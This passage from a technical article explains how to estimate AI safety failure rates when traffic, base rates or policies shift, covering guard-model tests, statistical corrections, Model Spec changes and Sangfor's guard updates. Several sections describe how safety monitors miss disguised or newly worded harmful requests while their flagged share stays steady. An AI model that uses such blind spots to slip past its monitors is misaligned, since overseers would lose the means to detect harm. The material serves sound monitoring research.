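| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The accuracy of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell by half, yet it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. It lets most prompts through, so its accuracy falls when fewer of them are harmless. Granite-Guardian's small gap in accuracy may also be due entirely to the proportion of harmless prompts in each set. However, the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard caught did fall, from about 90% to about a third.

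Young suggests that some guard models may have seen the public prompts in training, or may have learned the style of those prompts too closely, but acknowledges that the data are not enough to determine whether either happened. If either did, sensitivity measured on public prompts would overstate how well these models handle unfamiliar ones. The result for the new prompts shows how badly a good guard model can do on one subset of requests, but it is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, because Young chose the prompts to be difficult. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

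### When a small slice decides the failure rate

The modest errors in OpenAI's study are compatible with the collapse of Qwen3Guard. If a model fails on each kind of harmful request as often as before, and no kind becomes more than c times as common among harmful requests, the overall failure rate can rise by at most a factor of c. This is because each kind adds at most c times as much to the failure rate as it did before. In the two-language example, the second language became five times as common and the failure rate tripled. If no kind became more than 1.5 times as common, a failure rate of 2% could rise to at most 3%.

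Such drift is harmless if the claim has enough margin, or if the model fails about equally often on every kind of request. A month of ordinary chat with a similar model will often meet one of these conditions, which may be why old rates stayed fairly accurate in OpenAI's data.

The bound does not apply to a kind of request that the old traffic didn't contain, because any share at all is an infinite increase. If the new kind makes up a share e of harmful requests and the model fails on a share k of it, the old failure rate h becomes

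(1 − e) · h + e · k

Suppose a model fails on h = 2% of familiar harmful requests and k = 60% of a new kind. If the new kind makes up 1% of harmful requests, the overall failure rate rises to about 2.6%, and at 5% it rises to 4.9%. Above a share of about 3.2%, the new kind causes more than half of all failures. For a monitor that misses 10% of familiar harmful requests and two-thirds of unfamiliar ones, that threshold is about 13%.

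A much smaller slice of new requests can change the rate of a rare fault. Many of the faults in OpenAI's study occurred in about 5 of every 100,000 answers. A new kind of request that made up one in 10,000 requests and produced the fault half the time would double that rate. Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of 1,000 prompts, and a sample of that size would have a 90% chance of containing no such request. A replay of last month's conversations would contain none, however many the developer replayed. A hundred labelled tests of the new kind of request would be enough to show that the model fails on roughly half of such requests.

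## Estimating a changed share of harmful requests

The number of unsafe responses per million requests depends on both the failure rate and the share of requests that are harmful, and that share can change within weeks. On November 24, 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Three weeks earlier, experts did not yet see a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

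The NCSC's report concerns attacks on organisations, not requests to a model, and neither article gives figures. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that steer a language model through an attack. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that they combine these frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. A developer never sees the requests that attackers send to an open model on their own computers, but resold access adds harmful requests to the developer's traffic. The report is good evidence that misuse can grow quickly, but a developer has to estimate how far its own base rate has moved from its own traffic, usually with a monitor.

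### From the flagged share to the base rate

A monitor flags some harmful requests and some harmless ones. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the share of all traffic that it flags is

q = s·b + f·(1 − b)

The developer can count q without any new labels. If s and f are known from old labelled requests, the only unknown is b. Collecting the terms in b gives q = f + b·(s − f), and so

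b = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results.

Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 0.2% of traffic. The estimated base rate is then

(0.2% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.11%

The flagged share itself is nearly twice as high. For this monitor, it overstates any base rate below about 1%, because false alarms then outnumber missed harmful requests. It understates higher base rates.

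Errors in the false-positive rate affect the estimate most. If the rate is really 0.15%, the estimate drops from 0.11% to 0.06%, so an error of 0.05 percentage points cuts it in half. A much larger error in sensitivity changes the estimate less. If the monitor catches only 80% of harmful requests, the estimate rises to 0.13%.

False-positive rates this low are hard to measure. In a test on 10,000 harmless requests, a developer would expect 10 false flags. If it saw 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, so the base rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.17%. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 96,000 harmless requests.

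Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. With n requests in the new traffic, m₀ harmless labelled requests and m₁ harmful ones,

variance ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − b)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + b²·s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

With a million new requests, 10,000 labelled harmless requests and 1,000 labelled harmful ones, the standard error is 0.035 percentage points, about a third of the estimate. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate contributes 98% of the variance, so more traffic or more harmful test requests would help little. By this formula, a developer with a fixed labelling budget should label about 95 harmless requests for every harmful one. The invented assessment of 1,000 harmful requests behind the 2% claim would be nearly useless for estimating the share of harmful requests.

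The corrected estimate can be negative. If the monitor flagged only 0.08% of traffic, the formula would give a base rate of −0.02%. People usually report zero in that case, but random variation in the traffic is unlikely to produce a shortfall this large across a million requests. The false-positive rate has probably changed, or the old measurement of it was wrong.

A developer could avoid the problem by labelling a few hundred flagged requests. If half of them were harmful, correct flags would make up 0.1% of traffic, and dividing by the sensitivity would again give a base rate of 0.11%. This takes far fewer labels than measuring the false-positive rate, but it gives no information about the harmful requests the monitor missed.

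### Several kinds of misuse

Many monitors sort requests into several categories. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the correction to any number of classes. The method requires a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each label to requests of each true class. Here is one for an invented monitor.

| Monitor's label | Harmless requests | Malware requests | Fraud requests |
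|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98% | 10% | 20% |
| Malware | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| Fraud | 1% | 10% | 60% |

Suppose the monitor labels 4.1% of new traffic as malware and 5.9% as fraud. If a, m and u are the true shares of harmless, malware and fraud requests, then

0.01·a + 0.80·m + 0.20·u = 0.041

0.01·a + 0.10·m + 0.60·u = 0.059

a + m + u = 1

The solution is 90% harmless, 2% malware and 8% fraud. The raw labels doubled the malware share because the monitor mislabels a fifth of fraud requests as malware. In matrix form, if C is the confusion matrix, the vector of true shares is C⁻¹ times the vector of labelled shares. With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula.

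Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true shares as the data grow, under three conditions. Requests within each class must look as they did before, so that the change is a label shift. Every class in the new traffic must also appear in the old labelled data. The matrix must be invertible, which it is not if the monitor treats two classes identically. If the monitor often confuses two classes, an estimate is still possible, but its error is large.

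Each extra class also adds rates to measure. Lee and colleagues simulated reviews of 1,000 papers with six possible scores, where 250 of the papers deserved a "weak accept". A simulated judge gave that score to 312 papers on average. The correction, based on 200 labelled papers, brought the average down to 265, but its estimates varied about five times as much between runs as the uncorrected counts.

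### An iterative method for probabilities

Both corrections use only the label a monitor gives, although many monitors also produce a probability that the request is harmful. Saerens and colleagues, who described the medical example of label shift, devised a method that uses these probabilities. It starts from the old base rate and repeats two steps:

- Adjust the probability for each new request to fit the current guess at the base rate.
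- Average the adjusted probabilities to get the next guess.

The adjustment multiplies the classifier's odds that a request is harmful by the ratio of the guessed odds of harm in the traffic to the odds in the training data. This is needed because a classifier learns how common each class was in its training data. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, and they suspect the true share is even higher, because the classifier's predictions in unclear cases still reflect the 0.1% rate.

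The earlier traffic about locked phones shows how the iterations work. The old base rate was 10%. Averaging the old probabilities of harm (47% for requests with the wording, 2.4% for the rest) over the new traffic gave 13.1%, the answer under covariate shift. But if harmful requests have become more common and still look the same, both probabilities should be higher. At a base rate of 13.1%, they rise to 55% and 3.2%, and their average over the new traffic is 15.6%. Further rounds give 17.3% and 18.4%, and the estimates settle at 20%, the answer under label shift.

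A related method, described by González and colleagues, compares whole distributions of scores. It finds the mixture of old harmful and old harmless scores that best matches the scores in the new traffic, and takes the harmful share of that mixture as the base rate. If no mixture fits well, something other than the base rate has probably changed.

### Why harmful requests have to look the same

All of these methods assume that p(x|y) is unchanged, so the old values of s and f still apply, as in the earlier example of label shift. Strictly, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs only these two rates to stay the same, and the iterative method needs the distribution of scores within each group to do so. But without new labels, the main reason to expect either is that the requests in each group look the same as before.

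When this assumption fails, the error may go unnoticed. Suppose the base rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, while a new wording halves the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 45% and the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%. Per million requests, the expected number of flags barely changes, from 1,899 to 1,898, while the number of missed harmful requests rises from 100 to 1,100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
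| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 999 | 998 |
| Flagged share of traffic | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Estimated base rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 1,100 |

The number of missed requests has risen elevenfold, but the flagged share hasn't changed. If the model still fails on 2% of harmful requests, its unsafe responses to them have doubled from 20 to 40 per million.

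This happens whenever all the additional harmful requests use a wording the monitor never flags. The original 1,000 requests still produce 900 flags and the new 1,000 produce none, so the average sensitivity is 45%. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their three conditions, the class shares have changed if and only if the shares of the classifier's labels have changed. A developer who assumed that these conditions held here would conclude from the steady flagged share that misuse had not grown. The iterative method would fail in the same way if the new requests got the same scores as harmless ones. For a similar reason, Leong's detector missed most streams of prompts that had fooled DeBERTa.

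The attacks in the NCSC's report are a plausible source of such requests. Johnson quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how to search for weaknesses. The framework and the model worked out how, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. A monitor tested on detailed requests for exploit code might well miss instructions this brief. The Artex framework now attracts the most attention, but the NCSC names five others and notes that such tools come and go. Each probably prompts a model differently, so the wording of harmful requests could change with the tools. The frameworks were also designed for red-teaming, so an attacker and an authorised tester may send the same text.

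A change in harmless requests can produce the opposite error. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, monitors flagged at least twice as large a share of benign messages in one public collection as in another. If a change in the mix of harmless requests doubled the invented monitor's false-positive rate to 0.2%, the monitor would flag 0.29% of traffic, and the correction would give a base rate of 0.21%. The developer would think misuse had doubled, although only the harmless traffic had changed.

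### Correcting the verdicts of an AI judge

The same arithmetic applies to responses. Developers often use another language model to judge answers, then report the share it marks as unsafe. Lee and colleagues compared five ways to estimate the true share of correct answers from such a judge's grades. Four of the methods also use a calibration set, a smaller collection of answers that people have labelled.

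In their main simulation, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The table applies the five formulas to this judge when 50% of the new answers are correct. The middle columns give the estimate for three possible shares of correct answers in the calibration set. The last column gives the standard error when that share is also 50%, assuming 200 labelled answers and unlimited verdicts from the judge.

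| Method | Calibration set 25% correct | 50% correct | 75% correct | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the share the judge accepts | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Report the share correct in the calibration set | 25% | 50% | 75% | 3.5 |
| Correct the judge's score by its average error in the calibration set | 40% | 50% | 60% | 3.1 |
| Find how often each verdict was right in the calibration set, and apply this to the new verdicts | 32% | 50% | 66% | 2.8 |
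| Invert the confusion matrix | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4.6 |

Only the last method gives the right answer in every column. The third method, prediction-powered inference, fails because the judge's average error depends on the mix of answers. This judge overrates incorrect answers and underrates correct ones, so its errors cancel to a different extent in each set. The fourth method fails because it relies on how often an accepted answer is correct, which changes with the base rate, as precision does.

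The confusion-matrix correction has a larger variance because it divides by s − f, which is 0.6 for this judge, and so magnifies the noise in the measured rates. When nothing has shifted, its standard error is about 50% to 60% larger than those of the third and fourth methods. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator can have a higher variance than the alternatives, and suggest reducing it by choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to label. A developer would do better with one of the other two methods when confident that the base rate has not changed, but cannot assume this when trying to find out whether it has.

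People could also label a random sample of the new answers and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this for the same number of human labels. If a judge recognises correct and incorrect answers equally well, it has to be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct. For a class that makes up 0.1% of the data, the same formula requires about 99.9% accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

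Their evidence for robustness to a changed base rate comes from algebra and simulation. On Chatbot Arena, they split the votes randomly into test and calibration sets, so both had the same mix. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, far too wide to check a claimed failure rate of 2%.

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge makes the same errors on both sets, but note that the length or style of answers could break this assumption. They suggest measuring the judge's errors separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the results for each group and then combining them. This helps only with differences the developer has thought to record.

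Suppose a judge flags none of 10,000 responses as unsafe. If it is known to catch 90% of unsafe responses, the true rate of unsafe responses is probably below 0.03%. If nobody has measured its sensitivity, the result gives no upper limit, because a judge that never flags anything would also have produced a zero. Before treating the zero as evidence, a developer would need to show that the judge catches known unsafe responses of the kind that might occur in the traffic.

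### What happened with Amazon reviews

González and colleagues tested these methods under several kinds of shift. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, and counted a review as positive if it gave the product more than three stars. In each run, they trained a simple classifier on 5,000 reviews and then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. The table gives the average error in percentage points. Paired numbers are for shifts of the same size in opposite directions.

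| What changed | Saerens method | Average of unadjusted probabilities | Rogan–Gladen correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews, by 50 points | 2.4 and 2.9 | 16.0 and 16.2 | 8.9 and 8.6 |
| Share of book reviews, by 50 points | 2.3 and 3.0 | 1.3 and 1.4 | 2.5 and 2.9 |
| From books only to electronics only | 11.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| From electronics only to books only | 20.0 | 6.5 | 14.7 |

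The first row is a label shift. In the other three, the product category changed but the share of positive reviews stayed at half, so these are covariate shifts. The Saerens method was the most accurate of the three under the label shift, and plain averaging was the most accurate under the covariate shifts. Plain averaging uses the old probabilities unchanged, which is right when p(y|x) has not changed. The Saerens method adjusts them as if the base rate had changed. After a complete switch from electronics to books, its error was three times that of plain averaging.

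The Saerens method's error was only 1 to 2 points larger than the plain average's under the moderate covariate shift, but the plain average's error was about 13 points larger under the label shift of the same nominal size. When González and colleagues changed the product category and the share of positive reviews together, the Saerens method was usually more accurate, except in some of the most extreme cases. It is probably the better choice for someone who expects the base rate to change and the wording to change moderately.

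The simple correction is also designed for label shift, but it was off by nearly 9 points under label shift. González and colleagues traced its worst errors to training sets in which only 2% of the reviews belonged to one class, too few to measure the classifier's error rates on that class well. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the measured sensitivity and false-positive rate were also within 5 points of each other, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. Without these cases, the simple correction would have done about as well as most of the more elaborate methods.

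In another experiment, the researchers changed the share of positive reviews by adding or removing only positive reviews of books, much as a surge of misuse by one group would change the share of harmful requests. The methods that adjust for a new base rate became less accurate than under a pure label shift, because the positive reviews as a group no longer looked the same. Plain averaging became more accurate, but only because two of its errors happened to offset each other. González and colleagues note that this would be an ordinary label shift if each subgroup had its own label. A developer could label malware, fraud and other misuse separately and use the multi-class correction. This would handle growth in one known type of misuse, as long as the monitor can tell the types apart and requests within each type still look the same.

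These error sizes do not carry over to rare misuse. Even when the share of positive reviews did not shift, the Saerens method was off by 1.4 percentage points on average, which is 14 times a base rate of 0.1%. Larger samples would reduce that error, but González and colleagues did not test base rates close to 0.1%, except in samples with no positive reviews.

González and colleagues also designed an experiment on concept shift, in which they changed how many stars a review needs to count as positive. Suppose each of the five ratings is equally common, and the training labels count everything above one star as positive, which is 80% of reviews. If only five-star reviews count as positive under the new standard, the share falls to 20%. The text of the reviews hasn't changed, so an estimator trained on the old labels would still give about 80%. They knew of no estimator designed for this kind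 of shift and expected any solution to need further learning, possibly from new labelled examples.

The earlier ban on explanations of poisons raises the base rate of harmful requests from 0.1% to 0.3%, but the monitor still flags 0.19% of traffic, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays at 0.1%. If the developer relabelled the old requests under the new rule, and those requests included the newly banned questions about poisons in the right proportion, the measured sensitivity would fall to 30% and the same flagged share would give the correct base rate of 0.3%.

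## When the standard for a safe response changes

Relabelling the old requests corrected the base rate in the last example, but a developer will relabel them only if it knows that the correct labels have changed. Labels can change when the developer rewrites its rules, a legislature passes a law, or a fact about the world changes. They can also seem to change when the right response depends on something a monitor can't see, such as the user's age.

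### The developer rewrites its rules

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version groups the guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Many of the edits don't affect safety labels. For example, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance. One edit concerns safety and affects agents, which are models that act through tools.

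The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a section called "Control and communicate side effects". It required the model to limit side effects such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files, and to prefer steps that are easy to undo. The section had "root" authority, the highest level, so no developer or user could override it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the changelog for the new version, which makes the section a user-level principle. Users can explicitly override principles at that level.

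In one example from the 2025 version, a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails. The recommended response is to offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover them. Suppose the user also tells the agent to delete everything at once, with no list and no backup, and the agent does so. On a strict reading of the old rule, this is a violation, because a user can't waive a root rule. The new rule is a default that the user can waive, so the response is acceptable. A grader still applying the old rule would mark this acceptable response as a failure.

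On another reading, the label never changed. The old section judged side effects against the scope that the user and the agent had agreed on, and a user who demands immediate deletion has set that scope. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, assessed the edit as making no functional difference, given what users could already do. A developer who compares the two texts therefore still has to decide whether any labels have changed. The question arises only in tests where the user waives a precaution.

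Changing the rules doesn't retrain the model. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new version. The 2025 version instructed the model to pursue only goals that follow from the version it was trained on, and to ignore later versions. If graders switch to a new version before the model is trained on it, the measured failure rate can jump, as it did in the invented example of a ban on explaining poisons.

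### The law changes

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. If the standard is what EU law permits, the label for nearly every request to such an app changed that day. The labels for a general chatbot probably stayed the same, because many developers already prohibited these images. OpenAI, for example, described sexual deepfakes as a hard line in 2025. A new law therefore affects a safety claim only if the claim's standard depends on the law.

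A safety standard's dependence on the law can be easy to miss. Root rules in the 2025 Model Spec were partly meant to stop models from violating laws. When a legislature bans something, a rule of this kind covers it from the day the law applies, but a developer comparing the old and new versions of its own policy would find no difference. The same request can also fall under the ban in one country and outside it in another.

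### The facts change

In the 2025 Model Spec, the recommended response to a user who asks about suicide includes 988, the number of the US crisis line. Young LGBTQ callers could press 3 to reach specially trained counsellors until July 17, 2025, when the US government closed the option. A response that recommended pressing 3 then became inaccurate, although neither the request nor the developer's rules had changed.

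Callers could still reach a general counsellor, so this outdated advice was less dangerous than a disconnected number would have been. But a grader that compared responses with a reference answer written in June would still accept the advice, and might mark down a response that left it out.

### Context that the monitor cannot see

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, so the same question can require different responses for an adult and a 14-year-old. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask how to fast for several days, and the model gives them all an answer that is acceptable for adults but not for teenagers. If the share of teenagers rises from 5% to 20%, the number of unsafe responses rises from 50 to 200 a day, even though the text of the requests and responses stays the same.

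The standard hasn't changed here, although the text alone makes this look like a concept shift. If the service states the user's age in a system message, age is part of the request, and the mix of requests has shifted. A developer who records age can then reweight the old tests. If nobody knows the users' ages, the developer has the same problem as with the owners and thieves of locked phones.

Agents add more cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's new Model Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The instruction to pay may be identical in both cases. A monitor that reads only the instruction can't distinguish a routine payment from possible fraud, because the evidence is in the earlier invoices.

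The standard for a safe response also depends on what an agent's tools can reach. The 2025 Spec describes a coding assistant that edits the user's files directly because the user has chosen to apply code automatically. Without that setting, the same request would produce a suggestion that the user could ignore. If an administrator later connects the assistant to a live database, a mistake would do far more damage, even though the list of tools in the request may look the same.

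A monitor that reads only responses can similarly miss violations. Under the 2025 Spec, the model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks for it, but not for someone who wants to build one, even though the number is the same.

### Why the estimates do not move

A developer's safety figures come from old test labels, automated graders and monitors, which all preserve the old standard. The labels record past verdicts. A grader is usually a language model whose prompt contains the rules in force when it was written. A monitor is trained on labelled examples. The standard can change without any change in the traffic, and then nothing in the traffic shows that these sources are out of date.

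In the earlier example of a ban on explanations of poisons, suppose a grader catches 90% of the responses that are unsafe under the old rule and never flags a safe one. Before the ban, it flags 27 of the roughly 30 unsafe responses per million requests. After the ban, about 1,930 responses per million count as unsafe, but the grader still flags the same 27, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 1.4%. The developer, unaware of this drop, still divides 27 by 90% and estimates 30 unsafe responses per million.

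Other estimators give equally false reassurance. The mix of requests is the same, so the importance weights all equal 1, the reweighted failure rate stays at 2%, and the effective sample size is at its maximum. The monitor was trained on many poison questions labeled "harmless", so it probably classifies them with high confidence, and a method that counts low-confidence answers finds no more of them than before. Checking the grader against human labels helps only if the people labeling apply the new rule. Adding a second grader whose prompt contains the old rule doesn't help either.

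Freezing a grader makes sense when a developer compares measurements over time, as OpenAI did with its forecasts, but it is a mistake to treat the result as a judgment under the current rules. A developer can avoid this by grading the same stored responses under both the old and current rules. If the grader applies both versions equally well, any difference between the results comes only from the change in rules.

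### New wording and new content at Sangfor

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a guard model that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. Between April and June 2026, 15 new kinds of threat required an update to the guard, and the paper examines six in detail. Three disguised familiar harmful requests in an unfamiliar form. The other three used ordinary language but concerned subjects the guard had not learned to treat as harmful: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation that could lead to physical harm, and help with gambling.

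For each threat, staff confirmed the problem and collected at least 30 examples. Language models then wrote about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and Sangfor retrained the guard on a selection of them and its earlier data. For the new subjects, the harmless examples covered the same topics as the harmful ones, such as advice against gambling, so that the guard would not block the whole topic.

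The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity and reach 100 only when a guard makes no mistakes. The last column gives scores for AdaptiveGuard, a competing method that retrains a guard when prompts look statistically unusual.

| Threat | Sangfor's guard, March | Sangfor's guard after six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise A | 73 | 96 | 94 |
| Disguise B | 84 | 98 | 94 |
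| Disguise C | 58 | 97 | 93 |
| Misinformation about territory | 22 | 99 | 19 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61 | 99 | 70 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 98 | 86 |

An F1 score doesn't show whether a guard misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones. For two of the threats, Ming and colleagues also report these two rates separately, before any update and right after the update for each threat.

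| Threat | Harmful prompts flagged, before | After | Harmless prompts flagged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Disguise B | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The March guard missed more than half of the harmful requests about gambling. It already caught nearly all harmful prompts in disguise B, but it also blocked two-thirds of the harmless prompts in that style. These rates imply that about two-thirds of the test prompts for disguise B were harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would have scored about 80, close to the March guard's 84.

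New wording and new content also need different diagnoses. A disguised request for malware was already harmful under the old rules, so its label is the same and only the mix of requests has changed. Help with gambling is less clear. The guard merely lacked examples if the rules had always prohibited it, but the correct label changed if customers had accepted it until a bank objected. Newly regulated content, which Ming and colleagues list among the sources of such gaps, would be a true concept shift.

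New content was harder to detect automatically. AdaptiveGuard's detector did not flag either kind of misinformation, so the method never learned to catch them. The detector did flag gambling and the three disguises, so it can sometimes detect new content in ordinary language.

Sangfor's own system measures how far the meaning of each conversation is from the training data. This can identify an unfamiliar subject but not whether it is harmful, so the system sends clusters of at least 30 unusual conversations to staff, who decide whether they have found a new kind of harm, a harmless trend or noise. In practice, Sangfor learned of most such gaps from its customers.

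Little of this showed up on ordinary benchmarks. Over the six updates, the guard's scores on the new threats rose by 14 to 78 points, while its scores on six public benchmarks changed by about 3 points at most.

The low starting scores are partly due to selection, because Sangfor chose threats that had got past its guard, so they are not estimates for ordinary traffic. The high final scores show that new labels can close a known gap quickly. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

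The results are less encouraging about gaps nobody has found yet. The guard's score on disguise C stayed between 57 and 69 through five updates for other threats, and reached 97 only after it was trained on that disguise. The system also failed twice on one of the 15 threats, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff had to take over.

### Guard models that read the policy

The same tests show how guard models perform under a policy other than the one they were trained on. Ming and colleagues ran eight open guard models with their official prompt templates. The table shows F1 scores for four of them on Aegis, a general safety benchmark, and on Sangfor's three new subjects.

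| Guard model | Aegis | Territory | Physical harm | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89 | 21 | 55 | 63 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 86 | 11 | 89 | 84 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 71 | 0 | 64 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 66 | 1 | 67 | 29 |

None of the eight scored above 27 on misinformation about territory. Ming and colleagues attribute part of the gap to language, since ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard were built mainly around English. Another likely reason is that standards differ. Governments disagree about which claims about a disputed territory are false, and many developers have no rule on the subject, so a guard that flags nothing may be applying its own policy correctly.

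One solution is to let the guard read the current policy each time it judges a request. OpenAI released open models that do this, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. If a developer adds a sentence about gambling to the policy, such a guard can apply it to the next request without retraining. Sangfor uses the same idea when a language model checks the labels of new training examples. The model receives instructions written for that threat, because a general prompt about harm does not reliably separate gambling tips from an academic discussion of gambling.

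A guard that reads the policy can handle an announced change if it follows the text. But a model that learned in training to treat a topic as harmless might keep doing so whatever its prompt contains. A developer can test this by running the same requests under the old and new policies and checking that the verdicts change only where they should. In the poison example, a guard that correctly switched its verdict on 80% of the 2,000 newly banned requests would catch 2,500 of 3,000 harmful requests, or 83%, compared with 30% for the monitor that had learned only the old rule.

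Giving a guard the policy as input helps less with disguised requests. The policy already covers a disguised request for malware, but the guard may not recognise it. Ming and colleagues make this objection to methods that update only a guard's prompts or rules, although they did not test such a method. Even with the policy, a guard can't take account of a user's age or an agent's access rights unless someone includes them in its input.

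A grader also can't apply a rule that nobody has written. OpenAI hopes its models will use good judgement in such cases, and understand human intentions and values well enough to act when their instructions don't cover a situation. This may well produce better responses, but it makes them harder to grade, because the grader needs the same judgement and has no written rule to check its verdict against.

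### Dated changes and gradual ones

The new Model Spec and the EU ban each have a date, so a developer can list the tests each change affects, have people relabel them, and state which version of the rules was used for each published figure. For a law, the developer can start this work before it applies.

Even an announced revision can contain changes that are easy to overlook. Mowshowitz found many small edits in the new Spec, often scattered, and used a full comparison of the two versions to pick out the important ones. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2025 that the public version might not include every detail, and an outside evaluator can't date a change in a rule that only the developer sees.

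Some changes to the standard are gradual and have no clear date. Reviewers might become stricter about medical advice after a series of news stories, or more relaxed about a topic they see every day. New reviewers learn from their colleagues' decisions. No single decision looks like a new policy, but after a year the same response may get a different verdict. Since nothing prompts a relabelling, the developer has to schedule one, in which current reviewers judge a sample of old responses without seeing the old verdicts.

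Sangfor's threats fall somewhere in between. There were fifteen in two months, or about one every four days. Staff dated each one when they confirmed it, but by then the harmful requests had already reached customers' systems.

### When reviewers disagree

Relabelling assumes that there is a correct label to find, but careful reviewers can apply the same rules to the same response and reach different verdicts. Suppose two reviewers judge a model's responses to 1,000 harmful requests. Each marks 20 as unsafe and so reports a failure rate of 2%, but only 12 responses are on both lists. The rate is 1.2% if a response counts as unsafe only when both reviewers mark it, and 2.8% if one is enough. Testing more requests would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the rates closer together.

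The two reviewers give the same verdict on 98.4% of responses, but two people who each marked 20 responses at random would agree on about 96%, because almost all the responses are safe. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.59 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Of the 28 responses that at least one reviewer marked, both marked only 43%.

Disagreement between labelers can look like a concept shift. If a new team relabels the old responses under a revised policy and the failure rate rises from 2% to 2.8%, the cause may be the revised policy, or the new team may be stricter. The developer can separate the two effects by having the same people apply both versions of the policy.

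Clearer rules would settle some disputes. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases, where reviewers are most likely to disagree. Other disputes are about values, so no wording would settle them. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance the new Spec strikes.

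A developer can appoint someone to decide the disputed cases, which makes the labels definite but bases them on one person's reading of the rules. Alternatively, the developer can keep the disagreement in the data, since the probability p(v|x, r) need not be 0 or 1. If each of the 16 disputed responses counts as half a failure, the total is again 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A randomly chosen reviewer would report this rate on average. The rate can therefore change when the developer hires different reviewers, even if the rules and each reviewer's judgments stay the same.

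## Telling the kinds of shift apart with a small labelled sample

A developer often first learns of a shift from an alarm on unlabelled traffic. The alarm doesn't identify the kind of shift, and, as Leong's study showed, it may reflect a change in scores rather than a loss of accuracy. Several kinds of shift also tend to occur together. For example, a service might open in a new country, attract more malicious users and revise its policy in the same month.

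### What each kind of shift predicts

| | Requests | Monitor scores | Fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | A new blend of the old harmful and old harmless requests | A new blend of the old harmful and old harmless scores | The base rate has changed, but the model fails on the same share of harmful requests |
| Covariate shift | Some kinds of request are more common than before | Usually a change, but not always | Each narrow kind of request gets unsafe responses as often as before |
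| Concept shift | No change | No change | Some old requests or responses get a different label |

A developer can check the predictions about requests and scores on unlabelled traffic, but testing the predictions about labels takes labels.

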